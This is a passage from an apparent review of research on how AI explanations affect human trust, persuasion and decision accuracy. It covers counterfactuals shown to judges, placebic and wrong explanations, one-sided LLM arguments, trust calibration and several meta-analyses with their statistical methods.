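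The studies above assume that people will treat an explanation as relevant to their decision. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, found that judges did not. They interviewed eight sitting judges in two US states that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to score the risk that they will be arrested again or miss a court date. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

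The judges read realistic cases and thought aloud as they decided. After each decision, they saw counterfactual explanations, which listed single changes to the defendant's details that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient. For instance, one more missed court date might have led to closer supervision. The researchers hoped the explanations would show the judges how sensitive the tool was to small changes.

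At first, the judges took the changes as new facts about the defendant. One asked whether the defendant now had only one missed court date. Several were confused because some changes made the recommendation stricter and others more lenient, which made no sense if all the changes had happened. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

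Poor instructions don't seem to be the main reason. After the first four interviews, the researchers gave the other four judges a presentation on what counterfactuals are and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain them correctly, but they still did not use them to change their decisions. One judge did say they would question the tool if a small change moved its recommendation by several steps.

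Yacoby and colleagues attribute this to legal training. Judges often consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently, such as whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had been more careful. They don't ask what they would decide if the defendant had a different past. The researchers also warn that a judge could mistake a hypothetical conviction for a real one and detain someone because of it.

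The study did not measure the quality of the judges' decisions, so it can't show whether counterfactuals improved or worsened them. It does give a reason to be careful with measures of reliance, because one judge said that judges had been asked to follow the tool's recommendations so that researchers could assess its effects. Counting how often this judge agreed with the tool would mostly measure compliance with that request, regardless of the explanations.

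### Do professionals make the results more consistent?

Studies with professionals still give inconsistent results. The fraud studies used the same analysts, retailer and explanation methods but got different results. Heatmaps helped radiologists with X-rays but helped neurosurgeons little or not at all with brain scans.

Senoner and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of professionals and lay people. They repeated the circuit-board task with non-experts from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Heatmaps raised the non-experts' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, and the share of defects they found by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. For this task, a cheap online study would have given nearly the same result as one in the factory, probably because anyone can compare a highlighted spot with a reference photograph. Whether the explanation made the AI's answer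 easy to check seems to have mattered more than the checker's expertise.

The judges are a counterexample because their response came from professional rules about what may count in a decision. Lay people playing a judge might have used the counterfactuals readily. In Cau and Spano's loan study, counterfactuals seemed to improve lay people's decisions. Testing the intended users is therefore most important when their training affects what they will accept as a reason. On other tasks, it may add little beyond what prior knowledge of the subject already explains.

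Studies with professionals can also give less consistent results because experts are scarce and expensive. The three fraud analysts were the only ones available, and the 56 factory workers were everyone available on one shift; the researchers later excluded eight of them. With three people, researchers can't reliably separate an explanation's effect from individual habits. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they stopped using explanations that made no sense, while another checked them carefully. Replacing a single analyst could therefore change the average result.

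Expert participants also can't make up for a missing comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which an AI with explanations helped five anaesthetists predict dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery. It compared this help with the doctors' unaided judgement but not with the AI's predictions alone. The experiment is good evidence that the whole system could be useful in an operating theatre, but it can't show whether the explanations contributed anything.

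## Empty, wrong and one-sided explanations: what trust and persuasion respond to

When an explanation makes people trust an AI more, they may be responding to the information in it or simply to being given an explanation. Comparing people who got an explanation with people who got none can't separate the two. Some researchers have therefore tested explanations that are empty, wrong or one-sided. If these raise trust and agreement as much as good explanations do, a rise in either measure is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

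### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept an empty reason for a small inconvenience. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations in an app that recommended food raised trust about as much as real ones, though the study was small.

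Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain new information that people can use later. Online workers practised on up to ten chess puzzles about two tactics, forks and pins. When they chose a wrong move, an AI agent recommended the right one. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also read placebic text such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third also read actionable text such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help.

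In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers, Shymanski, Brue and Sen, describe a larger study on US Social Security pensions. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which hypothetical people should start claiming to get the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best ages and their own error. A placebic explanation might add that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable version would add that this person has a long lifespan, so filing later will increase their monthly payments. Participants then completed ten test scenarios without explanations.

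| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess: test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security: average test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both tests, people who had read actionable explanations did significantly better than people who had read placebic ones. The evidence that they did better than people with no explanations is weaker. That difference was not significant in chess, and in the pension study it was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error.

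The timing of the measurement also mattered. During chess practice, the group given placebic explanations had the highest scores, significantly above those of the group given no explanations. Researchers who looked only at these practice scores could have concluded that empty explanations work.

Despite the difference in content, the three groups in the chess study did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the agent. Nor did satisfaction differ significantly between the actionable and placebic groups in the pension study. But these results are not strong evidence that the groups were equally satisfied. Only about 30 people per group answered the chess survey, and a comparison of that size would miss a difference of 0.7 standard deviations about one time in five.

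For the pension study, Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether average ratings for the two kinds of explanation were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the agent narrowly passed. Satisfaction with the practice and ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not, and both were 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher for the actionable explanations. The abstract's statement that people rated the two kinds as equally satisfying therefore holds for one of the three measures.

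People who made smaller errors in the pension test were more satisfied with the practice (correlation of 0.39). They had seen their errors and bonuses before answering the survey, so their ratings may partly reflect how well they had done on the test.

Neither study asked about trust. Both tested people after the AI's help had ended, so nobody could improve their test score by following the AI, unlike in most studies of team performance. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to teach the task. The results show that people learn more from informative text than from empty text, but they don't show whether test scores would differ between faithful and unfaithful accounts of a model.

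### Heatmaps that mark the wrong places

A careful reader can object to a wrong explanation, and Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether people do in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*. They asked 1,058 people to guess a person's age from a photograph of their face. Some participants saw a model's guess, always from the same fairly accurate model, and some of these also saw one of three heatmaps. The genuine heatmap showed what the model had used, mostly the areas around the eyes and mouth and lines on the face. The second came from a different model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds gave away the age. The third marked random places near the edge of the photograph.

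People's guesses were off by 10.0 years on average without help and by 8.4 years when they saw the model's guess. The average error was 8.0 years with genuine heatmaps, 8.5 with wrong-model heatmaps and 8.7 with random ones, and none of these differences was significant. The heatmaps also made no significant difference to how close people's answers were to the model's. Chu and colleagues call this closeness "trust", though it measures reliance.

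Participants noticed the faults to some extent. They rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were, giving the genuine heatmaps 5.4 out of 7, those from the wrong model 5.1 and the random ones 4.7. One person wrote that the AI did a poor job of recognising faces but that the ages it gave sounded mostly correct, "so i sort of went with it".

That decision was sensible, because the model's guesses were useful. People who see a bad explanation attached to good answers should perhaps keep following the answers, and their reliance is then weak evidence about the explanation.

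The study can't rule out that content had some effect. Its results are compatible with random heatmaps moving people's answers up to about 1.5 years further from the model's, and with genuine ones moving them about 1.1 years closer. Lai and Tan, who collected more judgements in a study of hotel reviews, found that people followed the AI somewhat less with random highlights than with real ones. But Chu and colleagues found the same average error, 8.0 years, with genuine heatmaps as when they presented the model as a teammate called Pat and didn't explain how it worked.

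People may even rate a response lower because its explanation helped them see its flaws. *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024) studied systems that answer questions in conversation. Users rated responses as slightly more useful with accurate explanations than with faulty ones, but they gave the highest ratings to responses with no explanation, whether or not the response was good. The researchers suggest that explanations either cluttered the response or made users more critical of it. If users became more critical of bad responses, their lower ratings would suggest that the explanations helped.

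### One-sided support and arguments for and against

Language models can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested how people respond to such arguments on problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, on problems chosen so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

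Each of the five conditions had 25 participants. They saw the answer alone or with one of four additions: the reasoning trace (the text the model generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| | Answers judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
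|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The one-sided argument was the most persuasive. Compared with no explanation, it raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4. With arguments for and against, people accepted exactly as many answers as they did with no explanation, but acceptance of right answers rose by about 7 points and acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 7. A measure of persuasiveness would show no effect from the two-sided arguments, although they improved people's judgement.

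The paper also states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but its own figures don't support this. That share was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation. The researchers think this is because people with little knowledge of the subject can't judge an unexplained answer. Reasoning traces also didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers, and people made as many correct judgements with them as with arguments on both sides.

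The advantage of two-sided arguments is therefore mainly that people accepted fewer wrong answers, and that reduction may be due to chance. Each condition included about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction.

Participants' ratings were a poor guide to where the explanations came from. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the reasoning trace in only 57%. But a different model wrote the argument after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so the argument could not record how R1 reached its answer. The trace did come from R1, although researchers dispute how well such traces reflect what drives an answer.

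When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Being satisfied with a trace made people more likely to accept an answer but no better at judging it.

### Accurate descriptions of bad forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied written explanations of a model that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned SHAP scores into short texts. In an earlier study, texts of this kind had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 on qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The new study tested whether such texts were also useful.

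The same two language models, rather than people, acted as the readers and made all 2,730 judgements. Both are well behind current models. The results show how these two systems respond to text, and at most suggest what to look for in people.

In one test, readers estimated how large each forecast's error was. They were right 45% of the time without a text, 48% with the correct text and 46% with a placebic text, written for a different week. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that having a text raised confidence, whatever its content. This is plausible, but the rise was only about a tenth of a point, and for the mismatched texts it just missed significance.

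The texts did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. In two of them, accuracy was four or five points higher with the texts, and the margins of error were wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit. In one of these two, readers had to say how a forecast would change if its inputs changed. The other tested whether they had learned from earlier examples.

The clearest result came when the researchers gave the forecasting model false figures for past consumption, such as unusually low use in winter. The readers flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanatory text and 15% with one. The texts were written to describe what the model did with the false figures, and Lukassen and colleagues regard them as faithful. If so, faithful explanations made some bad forecasts look reasonable, at least to these readers.

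### Why equal persuasion gives unequal performance

In the loan example at the start, the same increase in persuasion helped the team or harmed it, depending on how often the AI was right. The general rule is easy to derive. Suppose a task has two possible answers, one of them right. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. People are right when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one, so team accuracy is

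T = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w).

Now suppose an explanation raises both acceptance rates by the same amount, *d*. The team gains *a* × *d* from accepting more right answers and loses (1 − *a*) × *d* from accepting more wrong ones. The change is

a × d − (1 − a) × d = d(2a − 1).

| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in team accuracy when *d* is 10 points | +8 | +5 | 0 | −2 |

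None of these changes comes from people getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

If acceptance of right and wrong answers changes by different amounts, *d*ᵣ and *d*𝓌, the change in team accuracy is *a* × *d*ᵣ − (1 − *a*) × *d*𝓌, where *a* is the AI's accuracy. In the exam study, reasoning traces and two-sided arguments tied at 60% correct judgements because the AI was right half of the time. If people kept the same acceptance rates for right and wrong answers with an AI that was 80% accurate, they would judge about 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with two-sided arguments. With an AI that was 30% accurate, the figures would be about 55% and 57%. In practice, people might accept more or fewer answers as they learned how accurate the AI was.

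The same calculation applies to the electricity forecasts. The texts made readers accept about 3 percentage points more of the good forecasts and 15 points more of the bad ones. When half the forecasts are bad, this lowers accuracy by about 6 points. If only a tenth were bad, accuracy would rise by 1.5 points, and the texts would appear to help.

Persuasion helps team accuracy more when a task has more than two possible answers. Someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, so accepting wrong advice does less harm. If people who reject wrong advice find the right answer only with probability *q*, the change in team accuracy becomes *d* × (*a* − *q*(1 − *a*)). With an AI that is 50% accurate and a *q* of one half, a 10-point rise in acceptance adds 2.5 points to team accuracy, compared with no change when there are only two answers.

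Experimenters often set *a* by selecting the trials. The exam study fixed it at 50%. Chu and colleagues used equal numbers of photographs on which the model was more accurate and less accurate than people. The strep-throat study set it at 100% by including only correct advice. Researchers have good reasons for such choices, since errors may otherwise be too rare to study, but the choice also helps determine whether an explanation seems to improve performance.

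When the AI is wrong 50% of the time, persuasion that affects right and wrong advice equally cancels out, so team accuracy depends only on how much more often people accept right answers than wrong ones. This makes the experiment useful for testing whether an explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong, but a poor guide to how much the explanation would help or harm people using a system that is right 95% of the time.

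Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, deliberately varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. They asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation that the researchers asked it to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. GPT-4o's predictions were roughly 70% accurate.

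People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw the prediction alone. Explanations written to be persuasive had a similar but only marginally significant effect. The effect seemed to taper off with explanations written to be extremely persuasive, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Since text written to persuade is not always persuasive, researchers need to measure its effect.

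Team accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference. By the formula, if an AI is 70% accurate, raising acceptance by 5 points for correct and wrong predictions alike would add only 2 points to team accuracy. A comparison of two groups of 80 people could not reliably detect a gain that small. An exploratory analysis also suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would reduce the gain further or reverse it. Marusich and colleagues tested that pattern only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirming.

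### Persuasion in recommender systems

No film or camera is the right recommendation for everyone, so researchers often study whether an explanation makes people want the recommended item. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers 217 publications on explanations in recommender systems and other advice-giving software. Its search ended in 2016, so it predates explanations written by modern language models.

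The results on persuasion conflict. Explanations that mention other people, such as how similar users rated a film, were persuasive in several studies. In one of them, a histogram was more persuasive than 20 other explanations. But another study found "people also viewed" less persuasive than a list of product features matched to the user's preferences. Combining tags with information about other people increased persuasion compared with no explanation, while tags alone reduced it.

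Persuasive explanations did not necessarily help people choose well. A common test of effectiveness compares how people rate an item based on the explanation with how they rate it once they know it better. A large gap in either direction means the explanation misled them. The study that found the histogram so persuasive found no effect on effectiveness. By contrast, three studies found that tags improved effectiveness.

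So a shop that chose its explanations by sales could reject tags, while one that chose them by how well they served customers could adopt them, and both could cite good evidence. An explanation that puts someone off a film they would have disliked helps them, even though it fails to persuade them to watch it.

Nunes and Jannach suggest that the accuracy of the underlying system and the subject of the study may explain some of the conflicting results on effectiveness. In one study they cite, explanations helped people only when the right recommendation was among those offered. The formula above depends on the AI's accuracy in the same way. Another study found that long explanations and ones that expressed strong confidence were more persuasive.

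### High trust and calibrated trust

There is still a case for measuring trust, because an explanation can't improve decisions if people refuse to use the system. Nunes and Jannach describe users' confidence in a system's advice as a key requirement for its adoption in many fields. They treat trust as contributing to a provider's goals, such as getting people to keep using the system. A hospital that has bought a reliable diagnostic tool has reason to know whether doctors trust it enough to use it.

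This argument supports using trust to measure whether people will use a system, but it doesn't show that more trust is better. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so it should be low when the system is unreliable. A researcher who knows only that an explanation raised trust from 3.2 to 3.6 on a five-point scale can't tell whether it brought people closer to the right level or further from it. In the food study, people placed more trust in the version of the AI whose errors they were worse at catching.

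People's trust in an AI can match its accuracy on average without helping them find its mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and people rate their trust in each answer from 0 to 100. An explanation that led them to rate every answer 90 would produce the highest average trust, but that trust would be too high. If they rated every answer 75, the average would match the AI's accuracy, but the ratings would be the same for right and wrong answers. If they rated right answers 90 and wrong ones 30, the average would still be 75, and the ratings would show them when to rely on the AI.

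In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to measure trust calibration in 418 people in the UK. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap. For each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. The researchers varied what people learned about the AI beforehand and which of five sets of cases they saw. They measured how far people's ratings were from the AI's actual performance.

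Learning about the AI's weaknesses did not lower trust. One group saw examples of confident and unconfident predictions, and also saw that blurring or rotating a picture could change the result a lot. Their average trust in the predictions was about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the examples were meant to raise trust or to serve as a warning. The effect on calibration was less consistent, and the two groups differed significantly in only three of six comparisons for trust in individual predictions.

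The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, while the introduction added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the AI matters more than information given in advance. But this result may partly reflect how they calculated calibration. If everyone gave a trust rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, people whose set had 70% accuracy would seem perfectly calibrated, while people whose set had 50% accuracy would not. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings, which suggests that people responded to the differences between sets much less than the 31% figure implies.

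Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. This may be because participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had no direct way to learn when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, gave participants feedback after every answer.

Another difficulty is that ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. People who say how much they trust a prediction may just be estimating how likely it is to be right. That would be reasonable, and it would make calibration easier to define, but such a rating would add little to a direct question about accuracy. Researchers also have to choose what to calibrate trust against. Ventura and colleagues used six benchmarks, including accuracy and recall (the share of melanomas that the AI finds). Recall may be the better standard for a patient worried about missing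 a cancer, and trust that matches the AI's overall accuracy could then be too high.

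## What the studies show when they are pooled

The experiments described so far suggest why explanations might help in one setting and not in another, but a single experiment can't show whether its result is typical. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and estimates how much they differ beyond what chance would produce. On average, explanations add very little to the accuracy of people who already see the AI's advice. Chance also seems to account for a good part of the disagreement between studies, at least among those similar enough to combine.

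### How to read a pooled result

Studies report performance on different scales, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In studies of explanations, the standard deviation is often around 10 percentage points of accuracy, so an effect of 0.1 means a difference of about one percentage point.

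The meta-analyses below use a random-effects average, which allows the true effect to vary between studies because their tasks and participants differ. It estimates the mean of those true effects. In the simplest version, each result gets a weight of

1 ÷ (v + τ²),

where v is the variance that comes from testing only a sample of people, and τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Large studies count for more, but less so when the true effects vary a lot.

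I² ("I-squared") is the share of the variation between results that sampling error doesn't explain. To calculate it, researchers measure each result's distance from the average in standard errors, square the distances and add them up. If every study had the same true effect, this sum, called Q, would be about one less than the number of results, k. So

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q.

For example, a Q of 20 from 11 results gives an I² of 50%.

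I² can be close to 100% even when the results of very large studies differ by a trivial amount, because those studies have almost no sampling error. I² therefore doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. A prediction interval is more useful for someone planning to use explanations, because it estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall. It is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only uncertainty about the average.

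### Explanations compared with AI advice alone

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found 393 articles but could use only nine. Eleven comparisons, with 999 participants, compared AI advice with explanations to the advice alone. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30 and an I² of 57%. The prediction interval for a new study ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that interval runs from about 6 points worse to 7 points better, so a designer could not predict from this evidence whether explanations would help or harm in a new system.

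The individual results varied widely. When Alufaisan and colleagues explained an AI's predictions with simple rules, people's accuracy fell from 64% to 60% in predicting recidivism and rose from 70% to 73% in predicting income, though the rise could easily be due to chance. The largest benefit, 1.36, came from comparing 15 people who saw examples with a control group that counted as only eight.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) included three times as many articles, 27 in all, covering 33 studies of classification tasks. The comparison with AI advice alone involved 7,706 participants and gave an average effect of 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, I² = 50%). The extra data made the average more certain but not much larger. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of this size is an improvement in accuracy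 of just under one percentage point.

### The same help against three baselines

Haag also compared explained AI advice with no help and found a moderate benefit, with an average effect of 0.52, but this combines the effect of the advice with the effect of explaining it.

Two other meta-analyses cover AI help in general, with or without explanations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By late October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Both meta-analyses also compare the human-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone. This stricter baseline is the standard for complementary performance.

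| Average effect compared with | AI with explanations, 2022 | AI with explanations, 2026 | Any AI help, 2024 | Generative AI help, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI advice but no explanation | 0.07 | 0.09 | | |
| The better of the person and the AI alone | | | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The four averages in the first row are similar, although the studies differ in their tasks and in the kind of AI. Changing the baseline makes a much larger difference. An author could cite a sound average to describe AI help as moderately beneficial, nearly useless or harmful. The rows don't come from identical sets of studies, so subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 only roughly estimates how much the advice contributes. But the food experiment shows the same drop within one study. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that its participants with explanations did 2.31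 standard deviations better than people without AI and 0.50 better than people who saw the AI's answers without explanations.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the baseline. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a form of explanation, so two of their 11 comparisons, including the most heavily weighted one, tested confidence scores. Haag put advice with a confidence score in the baseline. An experiment that adds highlighted words to a confidence score would therefore compare two kinds of explanation under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, but measure the benefit of explaining under Haag's.

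How teams compare with the third baseline depends heavily on who is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either member alone by 0.46 when the person was more accurate than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, worse than the AI. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

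The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, AI explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on this line of work. In the 2026 analysis, studies in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people working alone.

The newer result is weak evidence that the explanations caused the gains. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because they tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Studies with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. The baseline is the easiest one to beat, so explanations could produce this pattern simply by persuading people to follow a stronger AI. Generative AI may still have made explanations more useful, because its explanations can supply knowledge that a person lacks.

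### Risk of bias and type of explanation

Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. The tool covers problems such as unclear random assignment, dropping participants after the experiment and reporting results selectively. These problems matter more when the true effect is small. If explanations improve accuracy by less than one percentage point, having slightly more able participants in one group can affect accuracy more than the explanations do.

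| Average effect of AI with explanations (95% interval) | Low risk | Some concerns | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with AI advice alone | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |
| Compared with no help | 0.62 (0.34 to 0.91) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.81) | no studies |

Compared with advice alone, explanations did best in the studies with the highest risk of bias. The differences between the three risk groups were significant, but only four studies had a high risk. Without those four, the average effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and was no longer significant. The remaining studies therefore give little reason to think that explanations improve accuracy, though they don't rule out a gain of a percentage point or so.

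The second row shows the opposite pattern, so a higher risk of bias doesn't always go with larger effects. The ratings were also fairly lenient. Haag counted a study as low risk if the only concern was that its authors had not published a plan in advance, because researchers in many fields that study XAI rarely do so.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first was significantly above zero, but the intervals for examples (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21) are wide enough that either type could be as good as feature attributions or better. Haag concludes that the type of explanation "does not systematically affect" performance, which is too strong because the data are consistent with a difference of 0.3 between two types, three times the average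 benefit of explaining.

Schemmer and colleagues found a significant difference between text and tables. Compared with no help, AI help with explanations improved performance by 0.72 on text and 0.01 on tables. But 14 of the 23 text comparisons came from Bansal and colleagues' experiments, and six of the eight table comparisons came from Liu and colleagues. The result may therefore reflect how these two teams designed their studies more than a general difference between text and tables. Comparing against no help also can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's advice.

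### Pooled results on trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Elsewhere they give the average as 0.194. They call this correlation moderate in the abstract and weak in the results. Squaring it shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

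I² was 78%, higher than in either comparison of explanations with AI advice alone, but the correlations did not vary wildly. The published variance between studies, 0.009, implies a prediction interval from about 0 to 0.4, so most new studies would find at least a slight positive relationship.

Atf and Lewis's pooled correlation of 0.196 is hard to compare with the effect of explanations on performance in Haag's analysis. If the correlations came from experiments with equal groups, 0.196 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's figure, which would fit the many experiments in which trust rose but decisions did not improve. But some of the correlations may instead relate how explainable people thought a system was to how much they trusted it, because Atf and Lewis required studies to report statistics such as composite reliability, which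 researchers use to check questionnaires. People who like a system may rate it highly on both. Atf and Lewis also write that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and it is hard to see how these produce a correlation comparable to one from a rating scale.

### Is the disagreement more than noise?

Studies of a small effect can give inconsistent results even if the effect is the same in all of them. Haag's comparison with advice alone had 68 results, averaging 113 people each. Suppose explanations always improved performance by exactly 0.09, and every study split 113 people evenly between two groups. By chance, 95% of the results would then fall between about −0.28 and 0.46. About three in ten studies would find worse performance with explanations, and only about 7% would find a significant benefit. A study would need about 1,900 people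 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Differences in tasks or participants need not explain why one experiment finds a gain, another no effect and a third a loss. Haag's data give this some support. Five of the 68 results were unusually far from the average. Removing them cut I² from 50% to 15% but barely changed the average, which became 0.10. The differences between the remaining 63 results were no longer significant.

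The five results are unlikely to be noise. Removing them cut Q by nearly half, from 133 to 73, which puts them roughly 3.5 standard errors from the average. Chance would rarely produce even one result that extreme among 68. Haag suggests they reflect differences in context, though errors in the studies or in the data are also possible.

The figure of 15% may also make the remaining results look more uniform than they are, because removing the most extreme results from any collection tends to lower I². Calculated roughly from Haag's figures, the prediction interval is about −0.35 to 0.5 with all the results and −0.1 to 0.3 without the five extreme ones. Even the narrower interval includes slight harm and a benefit three times the average.

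A more serious limitation is that Haag's rules had already removed much of the variety. After the first checks, 235 articles had tested a relevant type of explanation on people and measured their performance. Haag excluded 208 of them:

- 82 had no suitable control group.
- 47 had an unsuitable design, such as testing the same people with and without explanations.
- 37 didn't measure performance as right or wrong decisions.
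- 19 didn't give people the explanation during the task.
- 15 asked people to predict the model's output.
- 8 lacked a standard deviation, and their authors didn't supply one.

These rules are sensible for calculating an average, but they remove several contrasts that earlier sections described. From the food study, Haag used only the examples in the decision task. Leaving out the prediction task and the ingredient lists removes both of the reversals that made the study important. The rules also exclude designs like those of the fraud studies, where the same analysts worked under every condition, and those of the chess and pension studies, which tested people after the AI's help had ended.

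Overall accuracy can also hide consistent effects that cancel out, as when explanations make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. Pooling such studies would give a low I² and an average effect near zero, even though the explanations strongly, and possibly dangerously, changed what people did.

Noise is therefore a good explanation for much of the disagreement about the narrow question of whether explanations improve accuracy on classification tasks for people who already see the AI's advice. It can't explain why trust and accuracy move in different directions within a study, because that happens with the same people and the same explanations. Haag's data also don't show what happens when researchers change the question.

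### Feedback as a possible cause

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause in how researchers run their experiments. They checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis were told the right answer after each case, and found that only ten included conditions with this feedback. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice, which gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

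When people had explanations but no feedback, teams scored 0.31 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 higher, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The estimated difference between these two conditions was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

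A lack of feedback could explain why explanations seem useless in so many experiments, but none of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback but also chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for a team to do better than either alone. Feedback also comes late or never in many real decisions. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

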